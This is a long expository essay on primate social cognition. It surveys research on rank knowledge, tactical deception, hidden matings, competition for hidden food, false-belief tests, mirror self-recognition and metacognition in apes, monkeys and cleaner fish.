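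The attacks were, if anything, less serious when a powerful bystander was present. Aggressors made physical contact in 36% of severe attacks with such a bystander and in 64% of those without one, which suggests that aggressors, like victims, paid attention to the audience. The size of the party made no difference to the screams. The self-centred rule cannot explain the screams either. Somebody who outranked the victim was present at 41 of the 42 severe attacks, so a victim that responded only to its own superiors would have exaggerated nearly every time.

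These attacks occurred naturally, so they may have differed in other ways. For instance, a low-ranking aggressor is more likely to have a superior nearby, and victims might scream differently at such aggressors regardless of who is listening. It is also uncertain whether exaggerating helps. Thirteen of the 16 cases in which bystanders responded actively to a victim involved a bystander who ranked at least as high as the aggressor, so the victims seem to have been screaming for the right audience. But victims received support in 10 of the 31 severe attacks with such a bystander present and in 2 of the 11 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

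Wittig, Crockford and colleagues (2014), in *Triadic social interactions operate across time*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 16 chimpanzees in the same forest. About two hours after a chimpanzee had fought and parted from its opponent without making up, they played it two aggressive barks from a third chimpanzee that had not been present at the fight. Each listener heard exactly the same barks on two occasions, once after fighting a close associate of the barking chimpanzee and once after fighting an opponent that had no such bond with it.

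The listeners looked longer and moved away more often when the barks came from the opponent's associate. The sounds were identical, so the listeners could only have distinguished the two occasions by connecting their own fight with what they knew about the other two chimpanzees. The result did not depend on the associates being close relatives, so a family resemblance cannot explain it. To test whether the listeners moved away because they expected the opponent to arrive with its associate, Wittig and colleagues ran five further trials in which they played a peaceful call from the associate and then, about an hour later, its barks. The listeners moved away more from the barks, so the associate's arrival was not enough to drive them off.

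This comes closer to power modeling than any experiment that measures only looking, because the chimpanzees acted on the chance that one animal would side with another. Female baboons also seem to act on the chance that relatives will side with each other. *Bioacoustic Field Research* describes an experiment, also by Wittig and colleagues, in which a female heard threat-grunts shortly after another female had threatened her. If the grunts came from a relative of her aggressor, she afterwards avoided both the relative and the aggressor.

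Monkeys can also use third-party knowledge to spot a chance to mate. When a female chacma baboon is fertile, a male often stays close to her for up to several days and keeps others away. Catherine Crockford and colleagues placed a low-ranking male between two loudspeakers 40 metres apart, as the same guide to playback research recounts. One speaker played the grunts of the male who was guarding a female, and the other played the call she gives when mating. Because the calls came from different places, it sounded as if she had left her guard and was mating with another male, so the listener might have a chance too. Listeners looked and walked towards the female's speaker more often than in two control trials. In one, the grunts came from a male who was not guarding her. In the other, the calls came from the original pair a day after they had separated, and the listeners showed little interest.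 The listeners had evidently kept track of a relationship that lasted only days.

### Species with less at stake

The baboons in all these experiments were chacma baboons, whose males compete intensely. Guinea baboons, which live in West Africa, form basic units of one main male with one to six females and their young, and several units live together in a larger party. The males tolerate one another well and fight so little that researchers cannot detect a clear dominance order among them.

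*How life in a tolerant society affects the attention to social information* (Fischer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 25 male Guinea baboons heard a female and a male exchange grunts. The exchange was ordinary if the two callers belonged to the same unit, but if they came from different units, it suggested that the female might have moved to a new male. The listeners looked longer after the ordinary exchange, the reverse of how chacma baboons respond. Fischer proposes that other males have little at stake when a female moves, because females choose their males in this species. In a crowded society, listeners may also dismiss an odd combination of voices as noise. *Grunt usage and social monitoring* (Faraut, 2019) adds that males with females of their own responded more strongly than males without, whichever version they heard.

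The Guinea baboons knew something about who belonged with whom, because otherwise they could not have told the two versions apart. But their response shows a weakness in the method. Researchers usually predict a longer look at the surprising version. If they also count a longer look at the ordinary version as evidence of knowledge, they are more likely to find "knowledge" by chance.

In *Male Guinea baboon tracking of female whereabouts*, Treschnak, Zinner and Fischer (2022) tested whether males keep track of where their females are. They waited until a female had walked out of her male's sight, then played her grunts either from the direction she had taken or from the opposite one, which should have surprised a male who knew where she had gone. The 22 males looked for about as long in both cases (medians of 2.8 and 2.9 seconds). In a separate test, males looked longer when they heard females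 from their own unit than females from another, so they probably recognised the voices. The researchers could not tell whether the males were unable to keep track of their females or did not bother to. They also tested the males only when the females were not sexually receptive, and a male may care more about a female's whereabouts when she is.

Tonkean macaques, another tolerant species, seem to pay more attention to friendship than to rank. Whitehouse and Meunier played recordings of quarrels between two females to 16 of them. Listeners who were friends with one caller looked for an average of 9.5 seconds if the two callers were also friends with each other, and 4.3 seconds if they were not. The callers' ranks and family ties had no detectable effect. But neither female clearly won or lost, so the quarrels did not contradict the rank order, and the macaques may still know it well. The listeners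 might also have been responding to which females were most central in the group, without remembering who was friends with whom.

Treschnak and colleagues argue that animals have more reason to monitor one another where power is unequally distributed. A complicated society alone does not seem to be enough, since Guinea baboons and geladas both live in societies with several levels, and geladas also failed to distinguish between likely and unlikely pairings of males and females. The explanation based on unequal power is plausible, but it rests on a few species and on experiments that are not closely matched. For example, the chacma males who went to investigate an unguarded female were responding to a fertile one, and Treschnak's Guinea baboons were not. Most of the chacma experiments also concerned rank, and researchers can hardly test male Guinea baboons with recordings of a rank reversal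 if the males have no clear rank order.

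## What does a deceiving primate understand?

A subordinate that knows who outranks whom can gain more by controlling what its superiors notice. Yeroen, the old male who helped to make and unmake alphas at Arnhem, once hurt his hand in a fight with Nikkie. For nearly a week he limped badly when Nikkie could see him and walked normally once he was behind him. Perhaps Yeroen wanted Nikkie to believe that he was badly hurt. But he may only have learned that Nikkie was gentler with him when he limped, which would not require any idea of what Nikkie believed.

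### A catalogue of tricks

De Waal's account of the limp is in a catalogue that the psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne began compiling in the 1980s. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and kept all 75 candidate cases they received, including doubtful ones. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) defines tactical deception as an act from the animal's normal repertoire that it performs, rarely, in an unusual context, where another animal familiar with the act is likely to misinterpret it to the performer's advantage. This excludes camouflage, which an animal can't put to a new use when that would help it. The definition does not require the animal to intend the deception.

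Some of the tricks involve only two animals. A baboon running from an attacker stopped and stared into the distance as if it had seen a predator, and the attacker stopped to look too and never resumed the chase. Others use a third animal's power. A young chacma baboon approached an adult female who was feeding on a patch of loosened turf and screamed, although she had not threatened it. The group's only adult male came running, the female retreated, and the youngster fed in her place. It did the same twice more within minutes. Whiten and Byrne note that this youngster screamed only when possible helpers were nearby but out of sight, where they could not see that nobody had attacked it.

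The case that best suggests an understanding of what others see is Hans Kummer's observation of a female hamadryas baboon. She spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres until she sat behind a rock half a metre high, where she groomed a young male. The leader of her unit would often not have tolerated this, but from where he was resting he could see her back and the top of her head, not her hands or the young male. Whiten and Byrne argue that a simple rule such as "move until I can't see him" does not explain this, because her posture fitted the leader's view and not her own. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied, in a commentary published with their paper, that she might have a purely physical notion of a line of sight. She would then not need to think about the leader's mind, just as a hunting animal can stay downwind of its prey without thinking about the prey's mind.

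Even a vivid record like this is weak evidence, because nobody knows how often the animal does the same thing when it has nothing to gain. One gorilla in the catalogue built six nests in 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant that interested her, but she may usually have built that many. Observers are likely to remember an act that looks like a successful trick and forget the same act when it has no effect. Pooling anecdotes from many observers guards against one person's mistake but does little to correct a bias they all share.

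Whiten and Byrne acknowledged these problems. They had also asked their colleagues how each animal had acquired its trick, and learned almost nothing. This gap matters because, as the sociologist John Baldwin pointed out in another commentary, an animal can deceive another by accident, benefit, and do it again, and after enough repetitions the behavior could look cunning.

Byrne and Whiten therefore went on to grade the evidence by how much understanding it implied. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, describe three levels:

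- At level 1, the animal misleads a competitor and benefits, but could have learned to do so by trial and error.
- At level 1.5, it also understands what the other animal can see.
- At level 2, it understands the deception itself and tries to manipulate what the other animal knows.

Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, adjusted an enlarged version of the catalogue for how much researchers had studied each group, and still found deception disproportionately common among baboons and especially chimpanzees. There were no cases from lemurs and their relatives. Monkeys and apes generally showed signs of working out what another animal saw, but the cases that implied attributing intentions came from great apes, mostly chimpanzees. This may be a real difference in intelligence, but it may also be partly a difference between observers, since Whiten and Byrne had wondered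 whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists keen to find cleverness.

Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue to compare deception with brain size in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). They found more reported deception in species with a larger neocortex, the part of the brain most enlarged in monkeys and apes, after adjusting for how much each species had been observed. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect. The sample was 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*.

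That finding has not held up well. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) added newer cases and analysed 24 species. Deception was reported more often in species that cooperate in more ways, counting coalitions, food sharing and help with infants, while neocortex size had no significant effect. In free-ranging animals, the estimated effect of neocortex size was positive but very uncertain, so a real effect remains possible. When captive animals were included, the estimate was close to zero. McNally and Jackson warn that both analyses rely heavily on the same anecdotes. Even a firm link with brain size would not show what a deceiver understands, because a bigger neocortex might simply help an animal learn faster which tricks work.

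### Hiding a mating

Systematic observation can remove some of the bias in anecdotes. Geladas, baboon relatives from the Ethiopian highlands, are good subjects because they live in open grassland and usually call loudly when they mate. A unit has one dominant male, up to a dozen females and sometimes a few subordinate males. The dominant male tries to keep the females to himself, but subordinates father about 17% of the offspring.

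Aliza le Roux and colleagues watched 19 units for three years, according to CBS News' *How baboons keep sexual infidelity hush-hush*. They recorded 939 matings between dominant males and their females and 93 between females and subordinate males. Females and subordinate males were more likely to mate when the dominant male was at least 20 metres away, and they were much less likely to call. The distance could simply reflect opportunity, but by keeping quiet the animals change their own behaviour in a way that makes detection less likely.

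The pairs had good reason to be quiet, because the dominant male attacked after about 20% of the illicit matings. According to the University of Michigan's *Secret rendezvous* (2013), he seldom mated with the female afterwards, so the researchers regard the attacks as punishment rather than competition for her. Le Roux thinks the pairs probably take account of what the dominant male can see and hear. Liesbeth Sterck, a biologist at Utrecht University, told reporters that their silence might just be a learned behavior, and punishment would teach it. Most of the punished animals soon mated illicitly again, but they could still have learned to be quieter. To decide between these explanations, we would want to know whether young geladas start out noisy, and whether a pair is quiet when the dominant male is close by but cannot hear them.

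Sterck and her colleagues tested directly whether rhesus and long-tailed macaques understand what the alpha male can see. They placed screens in the enclosures of four captive groups and moved most of them regularly so that the monkeys could not learn one safe spot. One group also had a screen with peepholes, through which a pair could keep watch. If the monkeys understood what the alpha male could see, they should have used the side of a screen that was hidden from him. Of 965 sexual interactions between females and non-alpha males, only 14 took place near a screen, six on the hidden side and eight on the side he could see.

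The monkeys hid by moving away from the alpha. All nine non-alpha rhesus males were farther from the alpha, on average, during sexual behaviour than at other times. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues place this at the lowest level of tactical deception, because a monkey could learn from experience that matings far from the alpha go undisturbed. In other experiments, long-tailed macaques have shown some ability to work out what another individual can see, so they may have this ability but not use it here. Moving away also has an advantage over hiding behind a screen, because a distant alpha takes longer to arrive.

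Other primates also adjust their sexual behaviour to their audience. Female chimpanzees, for example, suppress their mating calls when high-ranking females are present, according to *Female Chimpanzees Use Copulation Calls Flexibly to Prevent Social Competition*. To do this, a female has to notice which others are there and how they rank, but she doesn't need any idea of what they know.

### Competing for hidden food

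Food is easier to study than sex because experimenters can decide who knows where it is. In work published in 1974, the psychologist Emil Menzel hid food and showed only one chimpanzee in a group where it was. One chimpanzee he showed, Belle, led the others to the food until a male called Rock began to take it all. She then sat on the food until he had moved away, but Rock learned to push her aside. Next she sat farther off and waited for him to look elsewhere before going to the food. Rock began to look away, or even walk off, and then spin round as soon as she moved.

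Each of them seems to have been responding to what the other would do next. Each may have been thinking about the other's thoughts, or may have been learning by trial and error, since every change followed a failure of the previous tactic. *Chimpanzee uses manipulative gaze cues to conceal and reveal information* (2017) describes a similar experiment with a single pair, in which only the subordinate knew where the food was. The researchers measured how the timing of the subordinate's glances and movements related to the dominant's search. These measurements are more precise than an anecdote, but one pair cannot tell us much about chimpanzees in general.

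For a while, controlled experiments suggested that chimpanzees understood very little about seeing. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees avoided a person whose back was turned, but they begged from people with buckets over their heads, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Children aged two to five passed the same tests.

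Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues suspected that the begging was the problem, since chimpanzees more often compete for food than ask for it. In an experiment published in 2000, they put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of an enclosure. Some food lay in the open, and some lay behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it. The researchers then let both in, giving the subordinate a small head start. Subordinates reliably went for the food that the dominant could not see.

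In a 2001 follow-up, subordinates also preferred food that the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide. They did so even when the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched with another that had not, so the subordinates kept track of which rival had seen what. In a 2006 experiment, the rival was a human who would move the food out of reach, and the chimpanzees preferred to approach the food from behind an opaque barrier rather than a transparent one. These experiments are much better evidence than the catalogue because the researchers controlled what the rival could see and compared the chimpanzees' choices across conditions.

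### Minds or rules?

Povinelli was not persuaded. He and Jennifer Vonk argued that a chimpanzee could pass such tests by following rules about behaviour. If a subordinate has learned to avoid food that a dominant has faced, it will take the food behind the barrier, whether or not it has any notion of seeing. The 2001 experiment would require a slightly longer rule, to avoid food that this particular dominant has faced. An animal can learn about another's mind only through what it can observe, so whenever it seems to respond to a mental state, a sceptic can say that it responded only to what it observed. Philosophers call this the "logical problem".

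Defenders of mindreading reply that the number of rules keeps growing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a count by Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, who found that Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn needed at least nine rules to explain the chimpanzee experiments published by 2007. A single ability to represent seeing would explain the same results. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a chimpanzee that spends years among dangerous rivals has time to learn nine rules, and we don't know whether one general ability evolves more easily than several narrow ones.

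The logical problem also applies to people, who cannot observe minds directly either and who also infer what others see from where they are facing. If relying on visible cues meant that chimpanzees did not understand what others see, the same would be true of us. The useful question is therefore what an animal does with cues, and in particular whether it can cope with one that it has never before connected with anyone's behaviour.

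Cecilia Heyes proposed a test of this kind in 1998. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, which from a distance differed only in the colour of their frames. It would then meet others wearing the goggles. It would never have seen how anybody behaves in either pair, so it would have no rule about goggle-wearers to follow. If it treated wearers of the opaque pair as unable to see, it would have to be using what it had learned by wearing them itself.

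Katja Karg and colleagues ran a version with chimpanzees in 2015, using boxes with coloured lids. The chimpanzees first learned at close range which lid they could see through. During the test, both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but a human competitor could see into one box. The chimpanzees preferred to steal from the box the competitor could not see into. In a companion experiment without competition, they did not use their experience with the lids to work out what a person was looking at. The result in competition is hard to explain by rules about where a dominant animal is facing, because the competitor faced both boxes.

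The philosopher Kristin Andrews has raised a different objection to the goggles test, that an animal might learn what one can and can't *do* with certain goggles or buckets. A chimpanzee in Karg's experiment might likewise think that nobody gets food from one of the boxes by looking. That is less than a full concept of seeing but much more than a list of how dominants behave, because the animal would have extended something learned from its own case to somebody else.

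### Can apes exploit a mistake?

Hiding food keeps a rival ignorant, but an animal could also deceive a rival by giving it a false belief or exploiting one it already has. Krupenye and Call explain in *Theory of mind in animals* that a false belief is harder to represent than ignorance, because the animal must hold two conflicting pictures of the world instead of one picture and a record of which parts the rival lacks.

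For years apes failed tests of whether they understand that others can hold false beliefs. In these tests, a competitor or partner watched someone hide food but was absent when the food was moved. Apes that had seen the move did not take advantage of the other's mistake. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried a less demanding test. They showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked where the apes looked. In one film, a person in a gorilla costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. While the man is away getting a stick, the "gorilla" leaves. When the man came back to beat the haystacks, the apes tended to look at the one where he had last seen the gorilla, although they knew it was empty.

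In the combined data from this film and a similar one, the apes showed a significant tendency to look where the man's false belief would send him. Heyes suggested that ordinary processes of attention could produce the same looks, and proposed replacing the actors with inanimate objects that moved in similar ways. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tried this and found no evidence for her explanation. But an ape could still succeed by using a rule that agents look for things where they last saw them. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly offer an account between following such a rule and understanding beliefs, in which an animal keeps a "registration", a record that a certain individual encountered a certain object in a certain place. This record lets the animal predict much of what it could predict by attributing beliefs, without representing how things appear to the other individual.

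The film experiments were modelled on studies of human infants, and several attempts to repeat those studies have failed. These failures are a reason to put less weight on a small bias in where apes look, though they don't show that the ape result is wrong. A different kind of test, by David Buttelmann and colleagues in 2017, is therefore useful. A person put an object in one of two boxes, and someone else moved it to the other box, either in front of the person or while the person was away. The person then tried to open the first box, which was now empty and locked. Apes unlocked the box with the object in it significantly more often if the person had missed the move.

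Krupenye and Call point out that food was central to every false-belief test that apes had failed and absent from those they had passed. Food may distract apes or make it hard for them to control their impulses. If so, apes may be worst at using false beliefs in just the situations where a deceiver would benefit from them. The evidence that chimpanzees exploit a rival's false beliefs is much weaker than the fairly strong evidence that they exploit a rival's ignorance.

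The evidence for monkeys is weaker still. When free-ranging rhesus macaques watched a person who knew where an object was, they looked longer if the person searched in the wrong place. When the person had a false belief about the object's location, they looked equally long wherever the person searched, as if they had no expectation about where that would be. A second macaque study also found no sensitivity to false beliefs.

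In 2025, Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that in a cooperative task, three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often and more quickly when their human partner had not seen where it was. This is evidence against the idea that apes attend to what others know only to outdo them. But the bonobos may not have represented ignorance as such. They may point by default and hold back when they recognise that the partner already knows. The sample was also small and unusual, since the bonobos were used to working with people.

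### Does it take a model of oneself?

Kano and colleagues combined the goggles idea with the false-belief films in 2019. Apes first tried out a new kind of barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes found that it was also opaque from close up, while others, given a different version, found that they could see through it. They then watched a film in which an object was moved while a person was behind such a barrier. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards the old location, as if they expected the person to be mistaken. All the apes saw the person do the same things, so a rule based only on the person's visible behaviour can't explain the difference.

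This test and Karg's do not show that apes know something about their own minds, even though each animal had to carry over its own experience. Krupenye and Call come close to the opposite view when they write that attributing a false belief requires, by definition, an awareness of the distinction between self and other. An ape that expects a person to search in the wrong place must distinguish where the object is from where the person last saw it. But it can store the object's location as a plain fact about the world, without labeling that fact as its own belief.

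An ape that has stood behind the barrier may likewise remember that it blocks the view, which is a fact about the barrier. The ape could then apply this to anyone behind it without recalling that it was once the one who could not see. It might also use its own mind as a model. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* mentions the possibility that an animal works out what it would have done in another's situation, without assuming anything about the other's state of mind. The ape would then expect the other to do the same. It could use its mind this way without thinking about its mind, just as it can use its eyes without knowing how they work. Apes might do more than this, but we would need other evidence, such as tests of metacognition, to find out.

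A deceiver needs some information about itself. A chimpanzee that creeps towards food behind an opaque barrier has to treat its own body as something the rival could see, and a gelada that mates quietly has to control the sound it makes. This is self-position, at least in a simple form. The chimpanzee must know where it is and what would happen if the rival noticed it there, but it need not represent itself as thinking about these things.

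## How much do these animals know about themselves?

Monkeys keep track of where they stand in their group, but Seyfarth and Cheney wrote in 2000 that "they do not know what they know". On their view, a baboon cannot examine its own knowledge or become the object of its own attention. They have much better evidence that monkeys know their own standing than that monkeys lack this self-awareness.

Playbacks of rank reversals suggest that baboons know how others rank. To know its own rank, a baboon must also connect what it knows about others with what has happened to itself, and female chacma baboons seem to do this after a fight. The lower-ranking female usually retreats when she next meets her opponent, but she is more likely to stay put or even approach if researchers have first played her a recording of the opponent's grunt. Semioticon's *Lecture 8 Introduction* (2023), which includes a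 review of Cheney and Seyfarth's book *Baboon Metaphysics*, reports that a grunt from one of the opponent's relatives also makes her more willing to approach the opponent and that relative, but not the rest of the family. She seems to take the grunt as meant for her and to connect it with a fight in which the caller took no part.

The claim that monkeys cannot reflect on themselves is harder to support. Seyfarth and Cheney argue that a monkey could acquire all its social knowledge without reflecting, by watching others and learning what tends to follow from what. That may well be true, but an animal can have an ability that a particular task doesn't require. People can tie their shoes without thinking about themselves, though they are capable of doing so. To show that monkeys cannot reflect, researchers would have to find a task that requires reflection and that monkeys fail even when they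 have a reason to try. Seyfarth and Cheney themselves complained that almost all tests of self-awareness in primates had used mirrors.

### Chimpanzees in front of a mirror

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published his mark test on chimpanzees in 1970. Each of his young, wild-born chimpanzees spent ten days alone in a small cage with a full-length mirror, according to his *Self-Recognition in Primates*. At first they threatened and called to the reflection as though it were a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they were using it to groom places they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

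Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear with an odourless red dye that they could not feel. After they woke, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror present as without it. Some looked at or sniffed the fingers they had used. Chimpanzees that had never seen themselves in a mirror ignored the dye, so the others had presumably learned to recognise themselves during the ten days. However, the groups were tiny, with four chimpanzees that had mirror experience and two that did not, according to *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026).

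Monkeys did much worse. Gallup's macaques showed no sign of recognising themselves after up to 21 days with a mirror, and a macaque in a later study still showed none after more than 2,400 hours over five months. Other researchers gave olive baboons up to 250 hours with a mirror and tried to teach one to recognise itself by rewarding it with raisins, but neither approach worked. However, when monkeys see food or a person reflected in a mirror, they can learn to turn round and approach the real thing.

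Gallup concluded that chimpanzees have at least a rudimentary concept of self. He tied self-awareness to the ability to become the object of one's own attention, which Seyfarth and Cheney say monkeys lack. In people, this ability includes contemplating one's own death, which may be far beyond a chimpanzee that touches its own eyebrow.

Many chimpanzees show no sign of recognising themselves in a mirror. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* (Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which only 1 of 11 passed the mark test and another in which 30 of 92 used the mirror to examine themselves. About 80% of chimpanzees aged 8 to 16 show signs of recognising themselves, but only 35% of older ones do. Upbringing also matters, since Gallup found that chimpanzees reared in isolation did not recognise themselves.

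Vanhooland and colleagues studied 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at the zoo in Arnhem where de Waal had watched Yeroen, Luit and Nikkie. They left small hand-held mirrors in the enclosures for two weeks, and transparent pieces of plastic of the same shape for a week before and a week after. Without marking the animals, they counted how often an ape touched or groomed itself while looking into a mirror. They saw this 27 times. A female chimpanzee called Erika accounted for 22 and another, Tushi, for four. The last was a brief act by a gorilla, which the researchers thought too slight to count as self-recognition.

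Only 2 of the 15 chimpanzees recognised themselves in a mirror, fewer than expected for their ages. Erika, one of the two, used the mirror to inspect a small abscess on her nose and try to drain it. If she had not had the abscess, the researchers might have counted only one chimpanzee. The others may have been unable to recognise themselves, or may have had nothing on their faces they wanted to look at.

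The gorillas handled the objects for longer than the chimpanzees and held the mirrors up to their faces, so reluctance to look does not explain their failure. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, a review of 21 studies, reports mixed results, including one early study in which two of four gorillas passed the mark test. Orangutans recognise themselves, even though they are less closely related to humans and chimpanzees than gorillas are. Some researchers therefore suspect that gorillas lost the ability during their evolution, or that it is rare among them.

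Wild chimpanzees make it even harder to judge a whole species by the mirror test. Ahmad and colleagues cite a study in which one wild population had access to a large mirror for three years and showed no sign of self-recognition. It would be odd to conclude that chimpanzees acquire a self in captivity. Captive chimpanzees may instead learn something from living near people that wild ones do not, or wild chimpanzees may see the mirror too seldom to get over their fascination with it.

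### Baboons and a laser pointer

Until recently, researchers had given the mark test to only a few baboons, all in captivity. Ahmad and colleagues tested wild chacma baboons in two troops at Tsaobis Nature Park in Namibia. The baboons in the Botswana playback experiments were the same species but lived in a different habitat.

The researchers fixed mirrors near places where the baboons drank and made the marks with a laser pointer, so they never had to catch or drug an animal. To check whether baboons respond to a spot of light, they first shone it on a hand or foot, where the baboon could see it directly. The baboons touched it in 64.2% of 123 tests. The researchers then shone it on the cheek or ear of baboons that were looking into a mirror. The baboons touched the mark in only one of these 135 tests, on 51 animals. Without a mirror, they touched a mark on the cheek or ear in one of 103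 tests, so the mirror made no visible difference.

The test with the visible mark makes this result valuable because it counters the objection that the baboons saw the mark on their own faces and didn't care. Some doubt remains, because the researchers did not check how bright the laser looked in the mirror. The baboons also had little practice with the mirror. Before a mirror test, the median baboon had spent 15 minutes in front of it, and none had spent more than 200 minutes, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees needed two or three days. However, a few more hours probably wouldn't have helped, since the olive baboons failed after up to 250 hours.

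The Namibian baboons did seem to learn what a mirror does. Some peered at the reflected landscape and then turned round, as if to compare it with the real one. Baboons looking into the mirror often startled when a more dominant animal approached from far behind, and then checked over their shoulders. These are informal observations, and the baboons may sometimes have heard the other animal coming. If these observations are right, a baboon can use a mirror to watch for more dominant animals without recognising its own reflection.

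Some monkeys have recognised themselves after training. Ahmad and colleagues describe experiments in which rhesus macaques learned to link what they saw in a mirror with what they felt on their bodies. They then passed the mark test about as well as chimpanzees do. They also used the mirror in ways nobody had taught them, such as to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals. In *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, an experimenter gently touched a Japanese macaque and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a mirror. The macaque later touched a laser spot on her body that she could see only in the mirror, although she got no reward for it.

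Another disputed case involves monkeys with implants fixed to their heads for brain research. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* presents them as evidence of self-recognition, but sceptics reply that the monkeys could feel the implant as well as see it, and so may only have learned to associate the feeling with the sight. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* mentions marmosets that did not use the mirror to explore a mark on their bodies, even when researchers made the mark more interesting by using chocolate paste.

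Gallup has remained sceptical about monkeys. *Do animals have awareness of self?* quotes his warning that an animal can act as if it recognises itself in a mirror when it does not. But the trained macaques at least show that an untrained monkey's failure does not show what it can learn. *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, a commentary on this research by Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), raises the same difficulty, that failing the test hardly shows that an animal lacks the ability that passing can demonstrate.

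### Recognising a body and reflecting on a mind

The training also supports Mitchell's argument that the mark test measures whether an animal can match the body it sees to the body it feels. The macaques practised this matching and then recognised themselves. Touching a monkey in front of a mirror is very unlikely to have given it the ability to think about its own mind, so we have no reason to think that untrained monkeys are less reflective than trained ones.

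Some apes seem to do more than match movements from moment to moment. *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image* reports that three chimpanzees consistently removed stickers they saw on themselves in video delayed by up to four seconds, when the movements on the screen no longer coincided with their own. They did not respond this way to week-old footage, which could not show whether they had a sticker on their heads now. But a chimpanzee could still respond to the delayed video by learning to match its movements to a slightly late copy of them.

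Shorland, Genty and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* by showing eight bonobos old footage of themselves, so nothing on the screen depended on what they were doing at the time. The bonobos then had a large mirror in their enclosure for three months. When they saw the same footage again, they looked at it for less time than before, while their interest in footage of unfamiliar bonobos did not change. They had apparently learned what they look like, which is more than body-matching, but an animal can learn this without knowing its own motives.

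A further difficulty is that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, pass the mark test more reliably than chimpanzees. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) injected a brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin of the throat. All 14 fish in the standard test scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did so without one. Including an earlier experiment, 17 of 18 fish passed, compared with about 40% of 97 chimpanzees. The fish did not scrape at blue or green marks, which do not look like parasites, or when they saw a brown mark on another fish.

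Kohda and colleagues conclude that we must revise our view of either which animals are self-aware or what the test measures. Revising our view of the test seems more sensible, because it is hard to believe that wrasse reflect on themselves more than chimpanzees do. The result seems to depend a good deal on whether the animal cares about the mark. Wrasse clean parasites off other fish, so they have a strong reason to notice one on themselves, as Erika had a reason to look at her abscess.

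Failing the mark test also does not show that an animal lacks conscious experience. *Through the looking glass*, a paper on dolphins and mirrors, points out that macaques show the same behavioural and neural signs of conscious perception as people in identical experiments, although researchers dispute whether macaques can pass the test. Carrion crows fail the test but also show these signs.

An animal may understand one thing about its own body without understanding another. Vanhooland and colleagues gave the Arnhem apes a box of food with a lid on top. In the hardest version, the box stood on a pole, so an ape had to climb onto it and then get off the lid before lifting it. To do this without trial and error, the ape would have to understand that its own weight was keeping the lid shut. Chimpanzees succeeded in about 98% of attempts and gorillas in about 97%, and the apes that examined themselves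 in mirrors did no better than the rest. But nearly all the animals succeeded at the box task and failed at the mirror task, so the study could hardly have detected a relationship between the two. The apes might also have learned from one another, or got off because they felt the lid move. Still, the gorillas' success is a reason not to conclude that an animal knows nothing about itself because it fails at a mirror task.

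### Knowing that one doesn't know

Tests of metacognition come closer to reflective self-knowledge because they concern an animal's knowledge rather than its appearance. Metacognition is easy to confuse with ordinary memory. Semioticon's review gives the example of a dog that remembers its ball is under the sofa, but this dog needs to know only where the ball is. To show that it monitors its own memory, it would have to behave differently when it had forgotten, for instance by checking before committing to one place.

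J. David Smith and his colleagues looked for this ability in two rhesus monkeys, as Wright (2004) reports in *Monkeys Show They Know What They Know*. The monkeys saw a series of pictures, then a single picture, and chose "there", "not there" or "don't know" to indicate whether it had been in the series. People doing similar tasks remember the first and last pictures best, and tend to choose "don't know" for those in the middle. The monkeys did the same. Smith concluded that they were monitoring their memories.

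A simpler explanation is that the monkey responds to how familiar a picture seems. It could learn to give different answers for very familiar, slightly familiar and new pictures, just as it could learn to press three buttons for bright, dim and dark lights. "Don't know" would then be its answer to slightly familiar pictures, and it would not have to understand that slight familiarity is a sign of poor memory.

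Robert Hampton made this explanation harder to defend in 2001. He tested two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, he showed a monkey a picture and, after a delay, usually let it choose whether to take a memory test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining earned a less attractive food for certain. The monkey had to choose before it saw the pictures in the test, so it could not base its choice on how familiar they looked. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often when Hampton had not shown them any picture to remember.

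These monkeys must have been using some information about whether they remembered. But a memory, or the lack of one, can act as a learned cue. If a monkey has learned that taking the test usually earns a reward when a picture comes to mind and seldom does otherwise, it can choose well without thinking that it remembers or has forgotten. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued along these lines that beliefs and desires of varying strength can explain such behaviour without the animal having any thoughts about those beliefs.

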